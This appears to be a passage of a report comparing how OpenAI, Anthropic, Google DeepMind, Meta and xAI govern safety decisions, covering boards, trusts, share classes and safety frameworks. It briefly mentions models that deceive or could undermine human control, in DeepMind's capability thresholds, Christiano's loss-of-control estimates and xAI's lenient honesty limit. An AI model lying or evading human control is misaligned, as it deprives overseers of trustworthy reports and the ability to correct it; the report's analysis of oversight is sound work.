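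Even so, the delays are some evidence against a sweeping claim in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Lévesque (2026) argues there that the leading AI companies end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal structure. Delaying a commercial model usually costs money, so the SSC may have decided at least two cases against OpenAI's financial interest.

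### Overlapping boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. As Foundation directors, they owe their loyalty to the nonprofit and its mission, but as OpenAI Group directors, they must also weigh shareholders' returns in any decision outside safety and security. The Foundation can dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, but most of the people who would make that decision are among those directors.

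Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's voting rights will mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI considered such rights in February 2025, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who has written about OpenAI's nonprofit, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 agreement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, but she thought directors on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

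OpenAI says the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group overlap to "avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, because the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 knew too little about the company. Directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board should be better informed. A fully separate Foundation board would probably be more independent but know less about the company.

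The memorandum requires annual training from outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer to help directors manage their two roles. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but that board decides whether a business relationship compromises a director's judgment.

Critics say several directors have outside business interests tied to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of OpenAI published a year after the agreement, adds that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is an OpenAI partner. It also reports that Altman and Adam D'Angelo own stakes in the chip maker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. These ties give directors reasons to favour the company's growth,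 but they do not show that any director has acted against the mission.

The warrant also gives the Foundation a financial reason to favour growth. It depends on a tenfold rise in the October 2025 share price, which would value the company at about $5 trillion before counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that the prospect of this reward could bias the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) towards speed.

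### Staff and scope

The SSC's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to oversight, although it had hired people to run its grants. It had not appointed a chief executive. Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition took this as a sign that the Foundation neglects its supervisory role, but his answer to a question about research staff is weak evidence of how he sees the SSC.

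Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide, free of charge, the staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what that includes, the Foundation's board decides. A shortage of staff would therefore be partly the Foundation's own choice. However, staff borrowed from OpenAI Group would be checking their own employer. OpenAI has not published the agreement that covers this support, so outsiders cannot tell what the committee has requested or received.

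The memorandum also leaves "safety and security" undefined. OpenAI has published neither the September 2024 board resolution that lists the SSC's powers nor the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Testing a model for dangerous abilities plainly falls within the phrase, but a military contract or lobbying against an AI law might not. If a decision falls outside it, OpenAI Group's directors may weigh profit and the committee has no veto. Whoever interprets the phrase therefore determines which of OpenAI's activities the Foundation can stop. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract's wording.

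OpenAI has defended the structure as a whole. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) called it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". He also stressed that the Foundation's stake would pay for its charitable work, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. This funding addresses the complaint that the public gets nothing from OpenAI's success, but not the complaint that the Safety and Security Committee lacks independence and staff.

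### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback there. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and urged outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they could verify.

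Christiano can assess technical evidence himself, so the committee relies less on managers' summaries. Like Kolter, he attends OpenAI Group's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

OpenAI had promised that a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the commitment as requiring that at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter and Christiano clearly satisfy this requirement.

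California's memorandum is more ambiguous, because it calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, where NFP means the nonprofit. "Current" could refer to the directors of October 2025 or to those in office when the year ends, and Christiano counts only under the second reading. Under the first, one of the seven people then on both boards should have left OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's statement that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation fits the first reading. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but only barely.

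With the arrival of Vélez and Vince, the overlap between the two boards has grown from seven of the Foundation's eight directors to nine of 11. Moving an existing director would have reduced it to six.

### The mission report and a stock market listing

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. OpenAI had published no such report by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it needs time to cover its first full year.

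The report could reveal much to outsiders. The coalition wants it to explain the SSC's role in the decisions that led to the July incident, what support the committee receives, and each time the committee has delayed or halted a release.

AP (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 for a stock market listing. A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's rights. Class N stock keeps its powers while the Foundation holds it. The SSC's approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, which selling shares to the public would not cancel. California's memorandum ends only if the Attorney General and OpenAI both agree in writing.

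Companies usually adopt a new charter when they go public, which would give OpenAI an occasion to renegotiate the Foundation's rights. If the new charter weakened the Class N stock, the Foundation would have to approve it in writing and give California 21 days' notice. The Foundation's board could also give up the Class N stock altogether. The memorandum does not specifically require notice of that, though it would presumably count as a change of control. Most of the people making these decisions for the Foundation would also be directors of the company going public. In making them, they would owe loyalty to the Foundation, and the attorneys general could challenge a decision that breached this duty.

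Issuing new shares would also reduce the Foundation's stake, making it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. More investors could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, but the mission-only clause would give directors who delayed an unsafe model a strong defence if the delay counted as a safety decision. A stock market listing might help settle which decisions count, because a company must normally file its important contracts with its prospectus, and these could include the contract with the SSC.

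## Anthropic's trust, founder share and public listing

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI's business, it is a public benefit corporation (PBC), but no nonprofit controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of outsiders with no financial interest in the company, elects most of its directors. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, it also gave a company owned by seven of its founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions.

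### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, when it amended its charter at the end of a funding round to create Class T, a class of stock for the trust alone. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that some of its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company, and that its directors needed incentives to balance profit and public benefit when making them. Directors of any public benefit corporation may put the public first, but those elected by investors risk losing their seats if they do. Directors elected by the trust depend for their seats on trustees who gain nothing when the share price rises.

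The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board, which included two of the founders, chose the first five. One of them was Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Sitting trustees now choose new ones by majority vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they must first notify the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many.

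One of the five places was vacant shortly before the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the four people in office:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. He is the only one of the first five trustees who remains.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
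- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists advising the US government on national security, joined in October 2026.

The trust's formal power comes from a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It held 1,000 such shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one without changing the rights attached to them. Class T carries no right to profits and no vote on other shareholder matters, and it has no expiry date.

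According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus states that trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy. They can choose directors and give advice, and they reportedly advised on the release of the model Claude Mythos.

The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain acts, presumably so that it has time to act through its directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, these acts included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares under the charter that applied before the listing. A rule about transferring models would not normally cover a release, because customers who use a released model never receive its weights.

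### A narrow majority on the board

Before the listing, the holders of common stock elected two directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board. Investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It apparently also elected Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the trust, but loops inferred its role from which seats were left.

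Jay Kreps resigned from the trust's fourth seat in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October.

This vacancy mattered because four is the smallest majority on a board of seven. Suppose management wants to release a model and the three directors outside the trust's control agree. The trust's four directors can outvote them four to three, but lose by the same margin if management persuades one of the four. With the fourth seat empty, the trust's three remaining directors can at best tie the vote.

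Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break such a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So from May until at least early October, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but its directors could not outvote Dario Amodei and his allies. The trust could have changed that by filling the empty seat.

The listing kept four trust seats and three others but changed who controls the other three. All holders of voting stock now elect them together, in the general vote that also decides other shareholder matters. Preferred investors have lost their separate seat, and the founders' company has enough votes to fill all three.

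Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. A refusal could leave that seat empty and reduce the trust's directors to three again.

### Five classes of stock

The listing left Anthropic with five classes of common stock. The company called the structure "novel" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
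|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; together, 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
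| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The public can buy only Class A shares. Class N lets suppliers own a large part of Anthropic without voting. It is almost the reverse of OpenAI's Class N, which elects the board. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, not counting extra shares that the banks could sell. Class N also went to seven companies that bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the time of the listing: Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. If a holder sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A and gain votes.

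Anthropic placed another 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, in its Public Benefit Fund. These shares give the fund a financial stake but no vote on who runs the business.

### How the founders keep 50.1%

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special class of shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company had not given its leaders extra votes before.

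Many technology companies give founders shares with ten votes each. The founders' percentage then falls as the company sells more stock. Class F works differently because its number of votes is not fixed. It always has whatever number equals 50.1% of the total. If *A* is the number of votes held by everyone else and *F* is the number attached to the Class F share, then

*F* ÷ (*F* + *A*) = 0.501, so *F* = *A* × 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1.004 × *A*.

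If the other shares carry 100 votes, Class F carries about 100.4. If Anthropic sells new shares and the others grow to 150 votes, Class F grows to about 150.6. If Class F had stayed at 100.4, the founders' portion of the votes would have dropped to about 40%. The same adjustment happens when a business partner sells Class N shares and they convert to Class A.

Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million shares of ordinary Class A stock. If 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, the founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, which would leave the group with about 2% of the stock but still 50.1% of the general vote.

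The founders hold more than 50.1% of the votes while they keep their Class A shares, because those shares also carry votes. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, so a founder who gives stock away may still control its votes.

Dario and Daniela Amodei belong to the founders' company, along with Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic told Dina that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

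At least four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If fewer than four agree, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the Class A shareholders decide the outcome. For example, if they vote 60% to 40% for a proposal, the Class F votes divide the same way and the proposal gets 60% overall.

### What each group can do

Apart from such a deadlock, ordinary shareholders have almost no influence on the general vote. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. The main powers are divided as follows:

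| Group | Alone | Together with others |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes four directors | With the founders' company, chooses the whole board |
| The founders' company | Elects three directors and decides other general votes | With employees, can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* |
| Employees | Vote on certain limited matters | Can join the founders against the trust, on the same reading |
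| Class A holders | Decide general votes if the founders are deadlocked | With the founders' company, can carry a general vote by a large majority |

Popular AI warns against adding the trust's power to the founders' as though both were percentages of one vote. The founders cannot elect the trust's four directors with their 50.1%, and the trust's Class T share does not let it pass a shareholder resolution.

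Changing Anthropic's charter normally requires the agreement of both the board and the shareholders. The trust's four directors can block a proposal on the board if they vote together, and the founders can defeat it in the shareholder vote if they do the same. Ordinary charter changes therefore need support from at least some of the trust's directors and, unless the founders are deadlocked, from most of the founders.

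The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. They now need to hold $2 million in shares, which is about 22,500 shares at the 20 November closing price of $88.91. Before the listing, they needed 2% of the company, a stake worth $30 billion at its expected valuation of $1.5 trillion.

### Overriding or ending the trust

From the beginning, Anthropic treated the trust as an experiment it might have to correct. It said in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Press reports have put the necessary majority at 85% of voting power.

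That figure comes from an earlier charter, from when Anthropic was a private company. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the charter, which allowed changes to the trust's stock in two ways. One required separate majorities of several groups, including 50% of the earliest class of preferred stock, Series A, and 75% of the voting power of the other voting preferred stock. The other required 85% of all general voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock and any votes attached to Class T.

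Anthropic later changed these rules. When loops examined the charter in October 2026, it gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. They could convert Class T into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed and several other classes approved by large majorities. Any power to remove the trust without its consent had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public then.

The listing brought a new charter and the new employee class. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, read the October prospectus and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The 85% figure comes from an earlier charter and predates Class E and Class F, so it does not contradict this conclusion.

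The change in who votes matters more than the change in percentage. Under the 85% rule, any group with slightly more than 15% of the votes could protect the trust. If Anthropic had kept that rule and counted the Class F votes, the founders could have blocked any move against the trust. To make such a move themselves, they would have needed another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders now need the support of employees instead of most outside investors.

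This protects the trust well against investors who dislike its choices, since they cannot remove it without the founders' support. It protects the trust less against an alliance of founders and staff, who run the company the trust is supposed to oversee. Trustees who know such an alliance could overrule them may also avoid confronting it.

The employees' vote still restrains the founders, who cannot act against the trust on their own. OpenAI's staff overcame their board in 2023 by threatening to resign, whereas Anthropic's staff have a formal vote. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than outside investors do, but they may also own stock that loses value if the trust's directors delay a profitable model.

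### When the founders leave

Under a sunset clause, the Class F share disappears once the number of founders in the founders' company has been two or fewer for 90 days, so five of the seven have to leave first. If four leave, the remaining three still control 50.1% of the general vote, and two of those three can decide how to cast it.

A power that depends on particular people ends sooner than one they can sell or bequeath. But the condition depends only on how many founders remain, so ordinary shareholders cannot end Class F early if the founders make poor decisions.

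After Class F ends, Class A shares will decide the general vote, and the trust will keep its four seats. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until then and the trust to run it afterwards. The trust would no longer face a founder majority, but its formal power over management would not change.

Anthropic plans a further defence for that period by dividing the board into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. On a board of seven, two or three seats would come up for election each year. An investor who won every election would need at least two years to replace a majority, even if the trust no longer filled any seats. Delaware law also normally allows shareholders to remove members of such a staggered board only for cause.

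Staggered boards were once a common defence against hostile takeovers, but most large US companies have returned to electing every director each year. Annual elections make directors more responsive to investors. Anthropic wants its directors to be less responsive to investors, partly because it worries that the wrong people could gain control of dangerous AI. However, a staggered board protects poor directors as well as good ones.

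The filing also covers the case where the Class T share passes to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these offer limited protection because they leave directors wide discretion and the new holder could choose most of the directors.

### The controlled-company exemption and board committees

Nasdaq has lighter rules for controlled companies, in which a single person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Controlled companies do not need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic uses this exemption to let Daniela Amodei serve on its Nominating and Governance Committee.

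Trustees must also notify this committee before they choose a new trustee, so one of the founders learns in advance who is about to join the trust. The notice gives the company a chance to argue against a candidate before the trustees commit themselves, but it does not give the company a veto.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, and the trust apparently put both on the board. This makes the committee more independent of the founders than the nominating committee is. Narasimhan should have learned a good deal about testing risky products from running a drug company, but neither member is an AI researcher. OpenAI's equivalent committee includes Christiano, and its chair is a computer scientist.

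Two members are also very few for the committee's subject. They cannot settle a disagreement by a vote between themselves, and if either relies on management to explain a technical risk, half the committee is relying on management.

### The case for insulation

The founders' votes were meant to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In its prospectus, Anthropic described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

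If an ordinary public company held back a model for six months and its share price fell by a third, investors could vote out the directors or sell to a bidder who promised to release the model. Neither would work at Anthropic, because the founders and the trust choose the entire board, and someone who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. Anthropic's directors are therefore in a stronger position than Twitter's were when Musk made his offer.

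Investors have accepted similar arrangements elsewhere. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points.

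These figures suggest that a company as attractive as Anthropic can raise money without giving investors control. Its listing supports this, as Anthropic expects to raise about $117 billion after costs from the listing and the private sale. The figures do not measure safety or prove that founder control improves a company, since investors may simply tolerate it when a business is already promising.

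It protects Anthropic from shareholder pressure, but much of the commercial pressure on the company comes from contracts. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. The proceeds of the listing more than cover that amount, so Anthropic could probably afford to delay a model for a short time. A longer delay would be harder to afford, because most of the commitments come later and the company needs revenue to meet them.

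Some suppliers also provide finance. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom offers up to $42 billion to help pay for chips, at 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At that rate, an unpaid debt doubles in about eight years. Delaying a model could therefore make it harder for Anthropic to borrow or repay money, even though Google's shares carry no general vote.

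Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft's part in Altman's return to OpenAI is still a reason to take them seriously.

### Who can refuse a release?

On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker asked who at Anthropic gets to say no when safety and commercial interests conflict. The share classes determine who chooses the directors, but not who decides whether to release a model. Executives and staff decide how to build and deploy Claude, and the board supervises them. The trust can influence a particular release only by advising the company, persuading directors or replacing them.

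Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The description of its power is fair if the trust's four directors act together, but would be misleading if it suggested that trustees could simply veto a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to halt a release, but the Class T share gives Anthropic's trust no such right.

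Anthropic's trust is more independent than the OpenAI Foundation because its trustees, unlike most of the Foundation's directors, do not sit on the board of the business. This distance makes them harder to influence but also less well informed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the trustees have formal authority over who sits on the board but may lack the information to judge what those directors approve. To replace directors over a dangerous model, part-time trustees would have to learn of the danger, recognise that the directors are handling it badly and find better ones, perhaps within days.

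Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office in October have strong records in the last three fields, but none made a career in AI safety, though the physicist among them may be well placed to question technical claims. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, it may be better at noticing a dishonest executive than an inadequate safety test.

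The complaint that Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees is weaker now, since three of the four current trustees joined later. But trustees choose their own successors, so the original selection may still influence the kind of person who joins. Outsiders cannot easily correct this, because neither public shareholders nor the people Anthropic promises to benefit can vote on trustees.

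Secrecy makes it harder to judge how independent the trustees are. loops wanted Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a voting agreement that apparently applies to the trust and might restrict which directors it can appoint. A promise to choose certain people, or to consult management first, could greatly reduce the influence the trust gets from four board seats.

The criticism about vacancies is the most concrete, because vacancies affected the balance of votes on the board in 2026. A trust can reasonably take several months to find a director for a company valued at more than $1 trillion, but during those months Dario Amodei could break a tie on a board that was supposed to supervise him. A rule requiring the trust to fill a vacancy within a fixed period, or to name a temporary director, would close that gap without involving the trustees in daily management.

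## AI labs under a parent company or a single founder

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust each choose directors without owning most of the business. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable body. Google DeepMind answers to Google and its parent, Alphabet. Meta's founder holds most of the shareholder votes. xAI's parent is the rocket company SpaceX, which xAI's founder controls. These labs need fewer people's agreement to change course, so they may adapt faster, but fewer people can stop a mistake.

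### DeepMind's search for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. The sale gave DeepMind money and computing power, and its founders tried to keep control of what they built. According to the magazine *1843*, as reported by 9to5Google, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Neither company disclosed who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members.

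This right was strong, but it would apply only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI, which might never happen. Until then Google, as the owner, held what Grossman and Hart call the residual rights of control, including the right to set DeepMind's budget.

DeepMind's managers later tried to negotiate a more independent structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that they proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

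DeepMind had a weak bargaining position because it had already sold its shares. Its managers were asking Google to give back control it had paid for, and their main threat was to leave. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, still controlled the business when it negotiated its restructuring, and two attorneys general had a legal interest in the outcome. Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the 2014 agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of it still applies.

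### From subsidiary to part of Google

In April 2023, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Brain, the AI team in Google's research division, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis, a co-founder and the chief executive of DeepMind, led the combined unit. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023). The merger also made DeepMind responsible for Gemini, the model family behind many of Google's products. DeepMind had sought more independence from its parent company, but it now built the technology on which much of that company's business depended. Google later tightened the rules on what its researchers could publish.

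DeepMind's separation from Google narrowed again in August 2026, when Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. Pichai did not appoint a successor. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said that Google was absorbing the lab and moving power from London to California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. That autonomy would still depend on Pichai's consent.

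### Who approves a Gemini model

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, has two kinds of capability threshold. A model at a Critical Capability Level could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Tracked Capability Levels, new in this version, cover lesser but still significant harm.

The thresholds for misuse concern cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other thresholds concern AI research, and a model reaches the highest of these if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. A tracked level also covers models that are so stealthy and aware of their situation that Google cannot rule out that they would seriously undermine human control.

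Google tests a new frontier model against these thresholds before its first external release. It tests a later version again only if the version has improved enough to undermine the earlier judgment that its risks were acceptable. If a model reaches a threshold, staff develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For a Critical Capability Level they must also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" then decides whether to accept it. Whether the company needs this approval depends on the type of threshold and how it will use the model:

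| Threshold reached | External release | Internal deployment | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No special approval | No special approval | No special approval |
| Misuse | Approval needed | No special approval | No special approval |
| AI research or loss of human control | Approval needed | Approval needed for high-risk uses | No special approval |

High-risk internal uses include building Google's security infrastructure and automating AI research. The framework therefore covers engineers' use of an unreleased model on the company's own code, at least if the work is risky enough and the model has reached the right kind of threshold. It never requires approval of the remaining risk before training continues, but a separate security condition applies to further development because someone could steal the weights of a model that Google never releases.

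The recommended security rises with the threshold, but Google may accept less if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google may also consider competitors when deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable. If another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one can lower the standard for all.

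The framework does not identify the governance function that approves a model. Version 2.0, from February 2025, had named three bodies that might review a response to a dangerous capability: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. In April 2025 DeepMind's chief operating officer and its head of responsibility led the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed projects against Google's AI Principles. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, which dealt with extreme risks from more powerful systems. All three were internal bodies, so their members worked for the company whose model was under review.

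Version 3.1 replaces those committee names with three sentences about clear responsibilities, reviews and escalation. A Substack review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new thresholds and stronger security but calls the governance section thin and the external accountability limited. Leaving out the names lets Google reorganise its committees without amending the framework. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the right committee approved a release, or whether its members were independent of the team that built the model.

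Google publishes a good deal about the tests themselves. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers each type of misuse, with independent outside testing, and assesses at length whether people could lose control of the model. The report found that AI was automating some parts of Google's AI research but had not significantly accelerated that research from start to finish. Outsiders can examine this evidence, but they don't know who weighed it.

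### What Alphabet's board sees

Google must review the framework and its own compliance with it at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. The framework does not specify whether these bodies include Alphabet's board. It also does not require anyone to tell the board when a model crosses a threshold or when a committee accepts the remaining risk.

Alphabet's directors can ask for safety information and, because they oversee the whole company, have the legal power to stop a model. But a board that also supervises search, advertising and cloud computing has little time for any one AI model, like the overloaded overseer that Aghion and Tirole describe. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, has a written right to whatever safety information OpenAI Group's directors receive. Google's framework gives no Alphabet director an equivalent right.

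Sergey Brin, an Alphabet director, came out of retirement to work on AI, and a DeepMind engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on". He and his fellow founder Larry Page together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, so they can decide who sits on the board. Brin therefore has both formal authority and the information to use it, which is rare among the directors of AI developers. At a town hall meeting in April 2026, he urged DeepMind to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026).

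### One founder's votes at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and in 2025 he held about 61% of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. He can decide every director's election on his own. He has repeatedly voted down other shareholders' proposals to give each share one vote.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists Meta and xAI among 12 developers with published safety policies. Meta's first policy, from February 2025, classified models as moderate, high or critical risk. Meta said it would not release a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a critical-risk model. The commitment to stop development went further than Google's framework does.

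However, Meta's senior managers decided which category each model belonged to. They drew on internal and external research, but were not bound by any single test result. If they rated a model moderate, neither restriction applied. Outside experts could advise against that rating but could not reverse it. The managers reported to a chief executive whom nobody else could outvote.

### xAI inside SpaceX

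Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, but it had given up that status by May 2024. xAI later merged with the social network X, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026.

Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put Musk's share of SpaceX's votes before the listing at 85.1%. He was also its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. According to SpaceX's prospectus, holders of Class B shares elect a majority of the board, so Musk can choose those directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. Class A and Class B shareholders elect the remaining directors together, and Musk can choose those too while he holds a majority of the combined vote.

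Musk would still choose most of the board even if SpaceX sold enough Class A stock to reduce his combined voting share to 45%, though he could lose some elections for the remaining seats. According to an investment column republished by Stacker, his votes also decide whether anyone can remove him as chief executive and chairman. Like Anthropic, SpaceX planned to use Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies, which do not need a majority of independent directors.

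SpaceX's charter also lets Musk run businesses that compete with it, as Fortune (2026) reported. A safety process inside SpaceX covers only SpaceX's models, so if that process became inconvenient, Musk could pursue similar work at another of his companies without breaching the charter.

xAI's Risk Management Framework, published in August 2025, set some numerical limits. One allowed a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases on an honesty test called MASK. A fixed limit is easier for outsiders to check than a judgment that risk is "acceptable", but this one tolerated a great deal of lying. xAI also intended to make particular employees responsible for particular risks. The framework created no body above management that could block a release, and the voting rights described in SpaceX's prospectus leave Musk able to replace any director who tried.

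### Do these labs adapt faster?

Concentrated control makes some decisions quick. Pichai changed DeepMind's leadership with one announcement, and although many employees were upset, none had a formal way to reverse it. OpenAI's board also replaced its chief executive in a day in 2023, but had to reverse the decision within the week.

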